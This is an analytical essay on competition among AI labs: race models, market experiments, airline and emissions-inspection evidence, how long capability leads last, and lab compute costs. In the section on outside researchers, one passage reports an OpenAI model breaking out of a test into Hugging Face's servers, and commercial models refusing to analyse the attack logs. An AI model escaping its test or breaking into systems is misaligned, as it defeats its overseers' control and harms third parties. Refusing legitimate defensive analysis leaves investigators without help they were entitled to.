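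A careful lab can reduce the harm by holding back. If one of the three labs almost stops its capability research, the others cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This 18-point drop is 27 percent of the reduction that a rule binding all three labs would achieve. With only two labs, the chance is 53 percent, so in this model catastrophe is slightly less likely if a lab leaves than if it stays and holds back, and much less likely than if it stays and races.

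These numbers provide little evidence about the size of the effect in the real industry. The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and he set the reward for arriving early so that three labs would race at that speed. Every lab in the model is also equally careful, which leaves out most of what a safety-focused lab hopes to contribute. Models like this can show the direction of an effect if their assumptions hold, but not its size, such as how much Anthropic's entry has sped up its rivals.

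Whether adding labs makes them race harder or less hard can depend on the assumptions. The table's figures assume that the total danger at any given pace is fixed and divided among the labs. If each new lab adds its own danger instead, the labs may race less hard as their number grows, although the overall risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculated.

### Whether somebody else would race instead

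Defenders of safety-focused labs reply that the race would run at nearly the same speed without those labs. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* sums up the common form of this argument as "if we don't build it, then they will". The strength of this reply depends on who would enter if the careful lab left. The table below combines Gan's figures with invented assumptions about entry, starting from one careful lab and two careless ones.

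| Who else would enter | If the careful lab stays | If it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 careless rivals, 18 months | 2 careless labs, 27.7 months |
| One careless lab, but only if a place is free | 2 careless rivals, 18 months | 3 careless labs, 18 months |
| Two careless labs in any case | 4 careless rivals, 14.6 months | 4 careless labs, 14.6 months |

If nobody else can enter, the critics are right that the lab's leaving would slow the race. The reply to them is strongest when entry is so cheap that newcomers arrive anyway, because leaving then changes almost nothing. But in that case the lab is also keeping nobody out, which weakens the displacement premise.

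Displacement works best when someone is ready to fill a vacancy but cannot enter without one. This can happen even when entry costs little, if something else limits the number of labs, such as a shortage of chips, researchers or customers.

Karnofsky's version of the reply relies mainly on existing companies taking over a departing lab's money and talent. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, this would not cancel the whole benefit of leaving, because when fewer firms share the same resources, they spend less of them on speed. The remaining benefit would be outweighed only if the remaining firms were a good deal less careful than the one that left.

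Careless firms can give the same reply. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that, above a certain number of competitors, firms keep racing even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Each firm can be right that its own exit would change little, even if a joint exit would end the race.

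In the same model, a careful lab also has a reason to stay in the race, because if one firm commits convincingly to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors slow down as well. In Gan's model, this depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is small compared with what each lab would be worth without it, rivals respond to mild restraint by speeding up. A promise to keep pace with the fastest competitor would not slow rivals in either model, because they respond to a lab that is actually going slower.

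## What laboratory markets and other industries show about competition and restraint

Baumol's theory predicts that a firm cannot keep paying for precautions its customers don't value. But real buyers and sellers may care more about other people than the theory assumes, and new competitors may be less of a threat. Economists have tested both possibilities in laboratory markets and in industries such as air travel and vehicle inspection.

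### Markets in the laboratory

Bartling and Weber (2013), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, set up a small market at the University of Zurich. Six participants were sellers, five were buyers, and five were third parties who could only wait to see whether somebody else's purchase cost them money. In each round, a seller chose a price and one of two products:

| | Harmful product | Harmless product |
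|---|---|---|
| Cost to the seller | 0 points | 10 points |
| Value to the buyer | 50 points | 50 points |
| Loss to a third party | 60 points | None |

A loss of 60 points amounted to 15 Swiss francs. If everyone had cared only about money, sellers would have offered nothing but the harmful product, and competition would have pushed its price to zero.

Over 24 rounds, 44 percent of the products sold were harmless, and that share barely changed after the first few rounds. Buyers paid a premium for these products that rose from 2.7 points in the first six rounds to 4.8 in the last six, so by the end buyers and sellers were splitting the extra cost about equally.

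Bartling and Weber then increased the number of sellers from six to eight. Prices fell, as expected, but the harmless product's share rose to 54 percent, though the increase could be due to chance. One explanation they offer is that lower prices made buyers more willing to spend some of the savings on protecting a stranger.

This suggests that some customers will pay a premium for safety even in a competitive market, which is encouraging for a careful AI developer. But each seller in the experiment could sell only one item per round, so a careless seller who undercut the others gained at most one customer. An AI developer with enough computing power could take a much larger share of its rivals' customers.

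The buyers also knew exactly what harm they were doing. In two other versions, they saw only prices unless they clicked a button to learn which products were harmful. They clicked 73 percent of the time when it was free and 42 percent of the time when it cost one point. Those who didn't click mostly bought the harmful product. The harmless share still held up fairly well, at about 40 percent in both versions, but a company has no such easy way to learn how likely an AI model is to contribute to a catastrophe. A small and disputed chance of disaster is also easier to ignore than a certain loss of 15 francs.

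Whether the harm falls on one person or many seems to matter less. FORRT's *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a successful 2019 repeat of the experiment in which spreading the harm out only slightly changed people's willingness to avoid it.

Culture may matter too. Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) also report a study in China, where the harmful product was more common. In later work that the German science news service idw described, harmless products had about the same market share in both countries, and public discussion could encourage responsible trading. The finding about discussion slightly supports the hope that a developer can change what customers expect by talking openly about risk.

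Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, reached the gloomier conclusion that participants were more willing to let a mouse die for money when they bargained than when they decided alone. Of those who chose alone between €10 and the life of a laboratory mouse, about 46 percent took the money. Others bargained in pairs, as buyer and seller, over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Among the sellers, 72 percent were willing to accept €10 or less.

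Bartling and Weber objected that Falk and Szech's participants had no way to trade without killing the mouse, whereas many real markets offer a less harmful product at a higher price. Which experiment is closer to the AI market depends on where the danger comes from. Customers have something like the harmless product to choose if careful developers' models are much safer than careless developers' models, but not if any frontier model adds to the danger by speeding up the race.

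Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, in *Does market interaction erode moral values?*, reproduced Falk and Szech's main result, but their additional treatments showed that repetition, not the market, caused the erosion. The people in the market had played repeatedly, while those choosing alone had decided once. If repetition has the same effect outside the laboratory, a developer could become less cautious as it faces the same decision with every new model, even without a close rival.

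### Airlines and the threat of entry

Proponents of contestability theory favoured air travel as an example because planes are not a sunk cost. Soon after the United States stopped controlling routes and fares, Bailey and Panzar (1981) argued in *The Contestability of Airline Markets During the Transition to Deregulation* that the threat of entry would keep carriers with a monopoly on a route in check. They counted 1,686 nonstop domestic routes as of the start of 1980, of which 1,161 had only one carrier.

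In the year from July 1978, airlines added 449 nonstop routes and dropped 332. Bailey and Panzar judged that the medium and long routes of the smaller regional carriers were nearly perfectly contestable by late 1979. But entry was much easier for an airline that already operated at one or both of the airports. Of the 449 new routes, 270 linked two airports where the airline already operated, and only nine required it to open new stations at both ends.

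Later tests went against the strict form of the theory. Graham et al. found that fares in late 1980 and early 1981 still depended on how concentrated a market was. *Concentration, Potential Entry, and Performance* (Hurdle et al., 1989) rejected perfect contestability on 867 routes, although the number of potential entrants helped explain fares. *Hubs and High Fares* (Borenstein, 1989) showed that an airline with a large share of the passengers on a route and at its airports could charge more above cost. Smaller airlines on the same routes benefited little from the leader's high prices.

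Comparisons between routes can mislead, though. If a route is unusually cheap to fly for reasons the researcher can't measure, it may have both low fares and many airlines, even if the number of airlines has no effect on fares. Whinston and Collins (1990), in *Entry, Contestability, and Deregulated Airline Markets*, avoided this problem by looking at share prices. In a perfectly contestable market, incumbents have no excess profits to lose, so news that a competitor is entering shouldn't lower their value. Whinston and Collins collected 24 announcements from 1984 and 1985 in which the low-cost airline People Express said it would enter a route. On average, each incumbent on the route lost $3 million to $6 million in market value, at least 60 percent of the estimated value of its operating profits there. Incumbents' fares on these routes then fell by about 35 percent.

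Incumbents may still respond to a threat before anyone enters. *How do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2005) examines 704 routes that Southwest Airlines threatened to enter between 1993 and 2004. It counts a route as threatened once Southwest was operating at both airports but not yet flying between them. Southwest then had an 18.5 percent chance of starting the route in any quarter, around 70 times the usual chance.

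By the time Southwest arrived at the second airport, the incumbents' fares were 17 percent lower than two to three years earlier. After it started flying the route, they eventually fell to 29 percent below the old level, so more than half of Southwest's effect on fares came before it sold any seats on the route. The effect was narrow, since fares on routes from neighbouring airports in the same city didn't fall.

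The threat may have weakened since. *Network Effects and Incumbent Response to Entry Threats* (2025), which covers 1999 to 2022, found cuts of 6 to 8 percent before entry and 16 to 18 percent after it. Incumbents also added 10 to 40 percent more capacity before entry, which looks a bit like Stiglitz's monopolist replacing its plant early.

These studies suggest that a potential entrant matters most when it is nearly ready to enter. In AI, that would be a company that already has the chips, researchers and customers, not a start-up that might someday raise the money. A careful lab could have more room to spend on safety than Baumol's theory allows, then lose some of that room months before a well-prepared rival released anything. The analogy is weaker on costs, because much more of an AI developer's spending is sunk.

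### What happens to safety

In 1990, the economist Nancy Rose compared the finances and accident records of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with higher operating margins tended to have fewer accidents afterwards, and the link was clearest among small and medium-sized carriers. This fits the worry that competition can make a firm less safe by leaving it with less money, although something else, such as good management, could explain both the higher profits and the fewer accidents.

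Even so, air travel is a favourable case. A crash kills the airline's own customers and is widely reported, and investigators usually find the cause. AI developers have weaker reasons to be careful if the worst harm falls mostly on people who never bought the product, or if it is so rare that a careless developer can go years without an accident.

Vehicle emissions tests are closer to that situation. Drivers want their cars to pass, but other people breathe the exhaust too. If private stations compete for drivers, they have a reason to pass cars that should fail.

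*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 stations in New York State. Each additional competitor within about two city blocks raised a station's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so this increase meant passing one of every hundred cars that should have failed.

Several comparisons point to leniency as the cause. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. The effect was also concentrated in cars built before 2001, whose tests were easier to manipulate, and was close to zero for newer cars. If the same holds for AI, competition will do the most damage to precautions that outsiders can't check.

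New stations responded to local competition about four times as strongly as established ones. A new station without competitors nearby was slightly stricter than average, so newcomers weren't careless from the start. But they needed customers badly. About 40 percent of them closed within a year, and they couldn't attract drivers with lower prices because the state fixed the fee. A firm's position can therefore turn it into the careless entrant described in the displacement argument, whatever its founders intended.

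The effect was much larger in Chile, where many towns had only one inspection company until the government let in a second. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, followed the same cars at the same stations before and after a new competitor arrived in 13 local markets. Their explanation for the small American estimates is that stations there already faced so much competition that one more rival hardly mattered. They also point to a 1998 study of California by Hubbard, which found an effect in between:

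| Emissions tests | Change in competition | Usual pass rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | One more company in the local market | 90% | 5 points |
| California | At least one competitor in the same small postal area | 78.4% | 1.8 points |
| New York | One more station within 0.2 miles | 93% | Less than 0.1 points |

An increase from 90 to 95 percent means stations turned away half as many polluting cars. Most of the effect came with the first competitor, and later ones added little. Existing stations also became more lenient about six months before a new competitor opened, apparently to build a reputation for easy passes. Thirteen markets is a small sample, and the estimates get smaller and less precise if the model leaves out each station's long-run trend.

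Stations also became more lenient about brakes, lights and steering. This had no detectable effect on road accidents, while air pollution near the stations rose by about 20 percent. Barahona and colleagues suggest that drivers whose cars wrongly passed may have noticed the faults and fixed them later, or driven more carefully. Drivers had a personal reason to deal with bad brakes but not with a dirty exhaust. AI customers may similarly insist on a model that doesn't delete their files, while caring much less whether it could help a stranger make a weapon.

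These results provide evidence both for and against safety-focused labs. If the frontier already has several strong competitors, one more may add little pressure, which weakens the objection that a careful lab makes everyone else race. But incumbents in Chile did not stay strict when competitors arrived. In Vallenar, an isolated town north of Santiago, the original station's pass rate rose sharply after a competitor opened, and the two stations ended up with similar rates. A careful lab that stays in the market may likewise change its own behaviour more than it changes its rivals'.

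However, the size of the effect won't carry over. Chilean stations charged fixed prices and couldn't advertise, so leniency was one of the few ways they could compete. AI developers can compete on price and quality too. The Chilean incumbents also didn't enter the business to protect the public from pollution, whereas a safety-focused lab says it entered AI to protect the public from AI's risks. The closest parallel may be a private auditor that AI developers choose and pay to check their models, because the auditor would have the same reason to please its customers.

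Barahona and colleagues recommend having companies bid for the exclusive right to serve each local market. They don't think stricter enforcement would solve the problem, since government agents already visit inspection stations every week without warning and can recommend penalties. Ending a company's concession is about the harshest penalty they consider realistic. A similar policy for AI would give one developer enormous power, a problem that doesn't arise when a town has only one inspection station.

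### Voluntary standards with and without enforcement

Competitors can also try to agree on a common standard, as AI developers have partly done with their voluntary safety frameworks. American chemical companies did this in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Their trade association started a programme called Responsible Care and required its members to commit to safety and environmental principles. In its early years, the programme had no independent inspections and no real penalty for companies that ignored the principles.

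Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared toxic emissions between 1987 and 1996 from plants owned by members and non-members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme. They reported in 2000 that members had improved no faster than non-members, and probably more slowly. A company could benefit from the programme's reputation without improving its own practices. The study measured routine pollution, so Responsible Care may still have made large accidents less likely. But a voluntary AI standard would have the same weakness if nobody checked whether developers followed it.

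American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO sends experienced staff to inspect and grade each plant. Chief executives see how their plants compare with others, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. INPO is backed by a government regulator that can close plants. The regulator shut down Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect, but after the shutdown its criticism helped to force out the owner's top managers.

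Nuclear safety improved a great deal over the following decades, but the regulator also became stricter after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much INPO contributed. Frontier AI developers have some of the features that helped INPO. They are few in number, and a disaster at one could bring public anger and new laws for all of them. But most nuclear operators in INPO's early years were local monopolies whose regulators let them pass safety costs on to customers. They could share what they learned without helping a competitor, and no rival could take their customers by spending less on safety.

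## How long capability leads have lasted

The length of a lead is an input to the race models, but in a real market it is known only after a rival has caught up. Researchers therefore usually start from the date the follower caught up and count back to when the leader first reached the same level.

### Counting back from the follower

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first closed model with at least the same score. The lag is the number of days from the closed model's release to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

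The scores come from the Progress Index in Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so that researchers can compare models that were given different tests.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights public | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 days |
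| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, scored 337 when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier.

The lag at release understates how far behind open-weight models are between releases, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model arrives. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model and was 93 days behind.

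The answer also depends on which closed model you start from. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5's score on 4 November. Fable 5 may have stayed ahead of every open-weight model for up to 148 days, more than twice Kimi's lag on the day it was released.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) points out that the lag does not measure how far open-weight models are behind the best closed model. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, which was 31 points ahead of the best open-weight model. No one knows how long an open-weight model will need to close that gap.

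### Whether open-weight models are catching up

The research group Epoch AI estimates capability gaps with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of tests using a method described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were three months behind the best closed models on average. Its estimate for the period since January 2026 was four months, which *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described as a slight widening. The average gap in score was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

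These averages hide a lot of uncertainty about any one model. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, according to 心怡 (2026), in *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短*, an article on the Chinese news site ifeng. Raschka's lag of 95 days goes back from that date to OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5. On Epoch AI's published scores, the first closed model at K3's level was GPT-5.4 Pro, which gives a lag of 144 days. K3's score is also uncertain, and the lag would be 95 days at the top of its 90 percent range and 228 days at the bottom.

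Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think it is a mistake to track the gap between open and closed models on one set of tests, because people lose interest in a benchmark once developers have mastered it. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and compare the models of each era on tests from that era. In their account, a frontier lab starts each era by taking the lead with a new method, and others catch up once they work out what it did. The time open-weight models took to match the first closed model of an era roughly halved from each era to the next.

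The comparison across three eras is the best evidence that leads are shrinking, though three eras give only two comparisons. By the time other labs match the model that opened an era, the leading labs have usually released a better one, so matching that model doesn't mean reaching the frontier.

A simple trend line can mislead here. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the line of best fit on a popular chart of the lag on one index, and it reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, then did the same for 18 measures and found an average lag of just under five months, with almost no trend. On 3 December, Raschka's count, which used a different index, was 93 days.

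Human judgments show a similar pattern. On the website Arena, people vote for the better of two anonymous answers to the same question, and the site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the rating gap between the best closed and open-weight models on three dates. The last column below converts each gap with the standard chess formula.

| Date | Gap in Arena rating | How often voters would prefer the closed model |
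|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 174 points | 73% |
| August 2024 | 7 points | 51% |
| March 2026 | 49 points | 57% |

The gap nearly vanished and then reopened when OpenAI, Google and others released better closed models. This fits the cycles that Cloutier and colleagues describe, so a very small gap may be the low point of a cycle rather than lasting convergence.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. China leads among open-weight models, and in December 2026 its best one was about three months ahead of the best American one.

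### Leads among the leading labs

A safety-focused frontier lab faces a greater threat from other frontier labs than from open-weight developers, which are further behind. In March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 Arena points of one another, according to Stanford HAI, compared with about 97 points between the top four models a year earlier. With the smaller gap, voters would prefer the leading model's answer only about 53 percent of the time.

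The top-ranked model on Arena changes often. According to MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in July 2026* (2026), OpenAI led for more than a year until Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in March 2024, and the margins among the top ten are now often too small to be statistically significant. 心怡 reports 21 changes at the top in 39 months, or about one every eight weeks. But such counts can overstate how often companies lose the lead, because a company can replace its own model in first place.

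On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4 held the top spot for about a year, and Epoch AI found that no model since has lasted even a third as long. The runner-up is OpenAI's o1, at a little over three months. The dated scores from Epoch AI also make it possible to work out how long each record-holder stayed ahead of every other company, which is closer to what a capability lead means:

| Record-holder | Released | First rival to match it | Days |
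|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus | 352 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024 | o1-mini | 84 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2025 | o3 | 16 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 216 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 126 |
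| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 47 |

The 17 record-holding models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro led for a median of 96 days. A lab with a typical lead could delay a release by two months for testing and still keep about a month of its lead. A three-week delay would have erased Google's lead in the spring of 2025.

Although leads were short, OpenAI held first place on the same scores for 1,020 of the 1,183 days between the releases of GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5. It lost first place four times in that period and regained it within three months each time. A company can hold a position for years with leads that last only months, provided it keeps renewing them. This means a careful lab can't pause for long to make use of a lead if it wants to keep its position.

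A lab's position can also change suddenly. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, the model was 84 days behind OpenAI. Twelve days later, Anthropic released Fable 5 and took the lead.

Many of these leads are smaller than the error in the scores. o3 appears to have stayed ahead for 216 days, but xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.15 points of it after 84 days. Scores also change later. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* gives that model 152 points, while other Epoch AI tables give it about 150. ProPakistani reported in June 2026 that Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by one point. One Epoch AI table has Fable 5 ahead by 0.8 points, and another has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3.

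### What a five-point lead was worth

The size of a gap in scores can be a poor guide to how long a lead will last, as a later jump shows. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released two days earlier, at 174 points. The previous high was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Epoch AI says that only differences between scores on the index are meaningful. A gain of 5 points is a substantial improvement. Epoch says that when it launched the index, a gain of that size roughly matched a doubling of the METR time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time.

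To turn it into time, divide by the pace of the frontier, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year since September 2024:

5 ÷ 14 = 0.36 years, or a little over four months

By this estimate, Anthropic was four months ahead. On 17 November, eight days after the release, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's new model had roughly caught up.

The four-month figure is calculated correctly, but it measures how long the whole frontier would normally take to rise by 5 points. It would equal the length of Anthropic's lead only if OpenAI had been no further along than its last public model, and OpenAI already had a much better model nearly ready.

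### Why public scores can mislead

The public can only compare labs by when they release their models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached a given score earlier with private models. If every lab holds its models back for about the same time, release dates give the right gaps between labs but understate the best private model's lead over the best open-weight one. If one lab tests its models for longer than its rivals before release, its lead looks shorter than it is.

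Anthropic's lead in mid-2026 is hard to date for this reason. In April it gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview and cited a leap in hacking ability, and in June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class. Counting from April makes the lead two months longer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that outsiders couldn't test Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it publicly. Fable 5's scores were also hard to interpret because its safeguards passed some requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This happened on roughly 8 percent of the tasks when Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.

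Measured leads can also be too short, because followers that train for the test look closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch AI's index draws on well-known public benchmarks and takes some scores from developers. Stanford HAI reports that Meta was criticized in 2025 for tuning special versions of Llama 4 to climb the rankings, and possibly training on test questions, which Meta disputed.

DeepSeek-R1, the most famous case of catching up, was 130 days behind when it came out, but Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody used it for economically valuable work. However, they think Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, can handle many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

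Distillation could tie the follower's progress to the leader's. 心怡 reports that in July 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot of distilling Claude to train Kimi K3. Moonshot denied it and credited its own architecture. If Anthropic was right, K3's lag of 95 days partly reflects how quickly Moonshot can copy, and racing ahead would not leave Moonshot further behind. Anthropic would then lose less of its lead by slowing down than the lag suggests, since Moonshot would have less to copy.

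That would be good news for a lab that wants to use its lead for safety. It would also weaken the claim that powerful AI is coming at the same speed whatever careful labs do. But it would help little against OpenAI or Google, which have both set records and can't have done so just by copying Claude.

### Wider gaps outside the popular benchmarks

A general index averages skills that spread at different speeds. By Dborin's figures, open-weight models' lag in coding fell from 15 months to one or two, while their lag on most other measures grew somewhat. Much of the money is in coding, so followers have good reason to work on it first.

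The lag tends to be longer on less popular tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model at hacking, GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated the lag in this field at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). On a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly, the best score rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind. Few developers are likely to train for furniture assembly, so this result supports the suspicion that followers' scores on famous tests overstate their abilities.

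The leading labs' models also differ more on particular tasks than on the index, where GPT-5.5 was about 4 points behind Fable 5. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that Fable 5 succeeded on 16.1 percent of tasks in the Remote Labor Index, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. That index tests AI systems on complete freelance projects, such as animation and architecture. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, Fable 5 scored 88 percent and GPT-5.5 about 75 percent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

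These differences matter for the hope that AI systems will do much of the safety research, because that depends on how good they are at research and hardly at all on their average score.

### How old a model outsiders can study

The access premise, that safety research needs the strongest models, depends partly on how far behind outsiders are. In December 2026, an outside researcher could download a model about three months behind the public frontier in general ability and perhaps six or seven months behind in hacking. Few people would call a three-month gap "far behind", the situation Anthropic feared.

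Size is a more practical obstacle. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to 心怡, so it would need 2.8 terabytes of memory even at one byte per parameter, far more than any single chip has. A researcher with only a consumer graphics card has to use a smaller model, and Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models that fit on such a card match frontier performance from up to a year earlier.

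Researchers outside frontier labs are already doing useful work on these models. In October 2026, Epoch AI published a study in which GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The finding gives software makers a reason to shorten the delay between publishing a fix and shipping it.

Open-weight models can be the better tool. 心怡 describes an incident in July 2026 in which an OpenAI model broke out of a test and into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. American commercial models refused to help analyse the attack logs because of their safety restrictions, so the investigators used GLM 5.2 on their own machines.

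Some dangers, though, may appear too suddenly for a model several months old to reveal them. Suppose a developer's newest model could break into a well-defended company network, but its model from six months earlier always failed. Researchers working only with the open-weight model that was best at hacking would probably see it fail too, and might conclude that the network was safe.

A case like that would support the access premise, but the testers wouldn't have to build frontier models themselves. They would need the developer's cooperation to test a model before its release or without its safeguards. If developers cooperated, a government body could do some of the work that Anthropic thought required a safety-focused lab. The argument for such a lab is stronger for research that retrains the newest models or examines their inner workings, because a developer is less likely to share a model's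 weights than to allow a test.

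## What entry costs, and whether firms that fell behind came back

A lab would have less to lose by leaving the frontier if it could buy its way back later. The difficulty of returning depends on how much entry costs and how much of that cost is sunk.

### Training runs

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates of the most expensive training run to date. By July 2026 the record was hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of training GPT-4 in 2023. The record had about doubled each year, a little slower than the 2.4-fold yearly rise Epoch AI found in 2024 for the period since 2016.

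These figures cover only the run that produces the final model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, basic research and generating synthetic training data. This split comes from one company in one year, but if it is typical, a newcomer that budgets only for the final training run will have about a tenth of the money it needs for research computing.

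This money is sunk, except for what the finished model can still earn, and those earnings shrink quickly. Roodman (2026) found in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, averaged over five tests in maths, science and games of skill. At that rate, work that costs $1 on a new model costs 28 cents six months later and 8 cents after a year. A company that stopped developing could keep selling its last model, but within half a year competitors would offer the same quality for about a quarter of the price.

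### Computing capacity

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its computing bill is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Most of the money goes on developing models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of the year, compared with $2.4 billion for serving customers.

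How much of this cost is sunk depends on the contract. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes two contracts at opposite extremes. In one, Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, and either side can cancel on ninety days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice, it would owe about three months' rent, or $3.75 billion. The other is a twenty-year lease on a data centre campus in Kentucky.

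Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, quotes the company's statement that short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. A hit-and-run entrant would have to pay that higher price for as long as it stayed in the market, while its established rivals used cheaper long-term contracts.

Anthropic has mostly chosen the long contracts. Its filing of 2 November 2026 listed $895.4 billion of future spending commitments, largely for computing and infrastructure, and a filing eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) gives the timing of the earlier total:

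| When payments fall due | Amount |
|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion |
| After 2030, nearly all by 2045 | $447.9 billion |

Anthropic has not spent this money yet, and it might not have to pay all of it. Agreements worth $213.8 billion include termination rights or depend on conditions, such as a supplier securing financing for construction. The other $681.6 billion is on firmer terms. With limited exceptions, Anthropic owes at least $121.3 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon whether or not it uses the capacity.

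Other companies carry part of a lab's financial risk. According to Cape Fear Advisors, one financing vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip company Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. If a lab failed, its shareholders would lose their investment, and its suppliers and their lenders would absorb much of the remaining loss. The lab's owners therefore stand to lose less than the full value of its contracts, but a newcomer first has to persuade suppliers to take that risk.

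Chips hold their value better than models do, because another developer can use them. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic's deals with SpaceX could be worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. SpaceX owns the chips and has its own AI business, built on Elon Musk's xAI, so it can earn money from capacity it doesn't need for its own models.

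Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, which leaves plenty outside the leading labs. But the biggest providers of rented capacity include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI. Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could put their own needs first and learn about its plans from its orders. A newcomer would face the same risks with much less bargaining power.

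### Staff, data and customers

Epoch AI estimates that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. A company can't recover salaries it has already paid, but it can stop paying new ones, and a rival may pay for the whole team. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a start-up that had raised about $1.5 billion to build its own large models, and agreed to pay the start-up roughly $650 million, mainly for a licence to its technology. Inflection's investors recovered a good part of their money, but the company no longer had the people it needed to try again.

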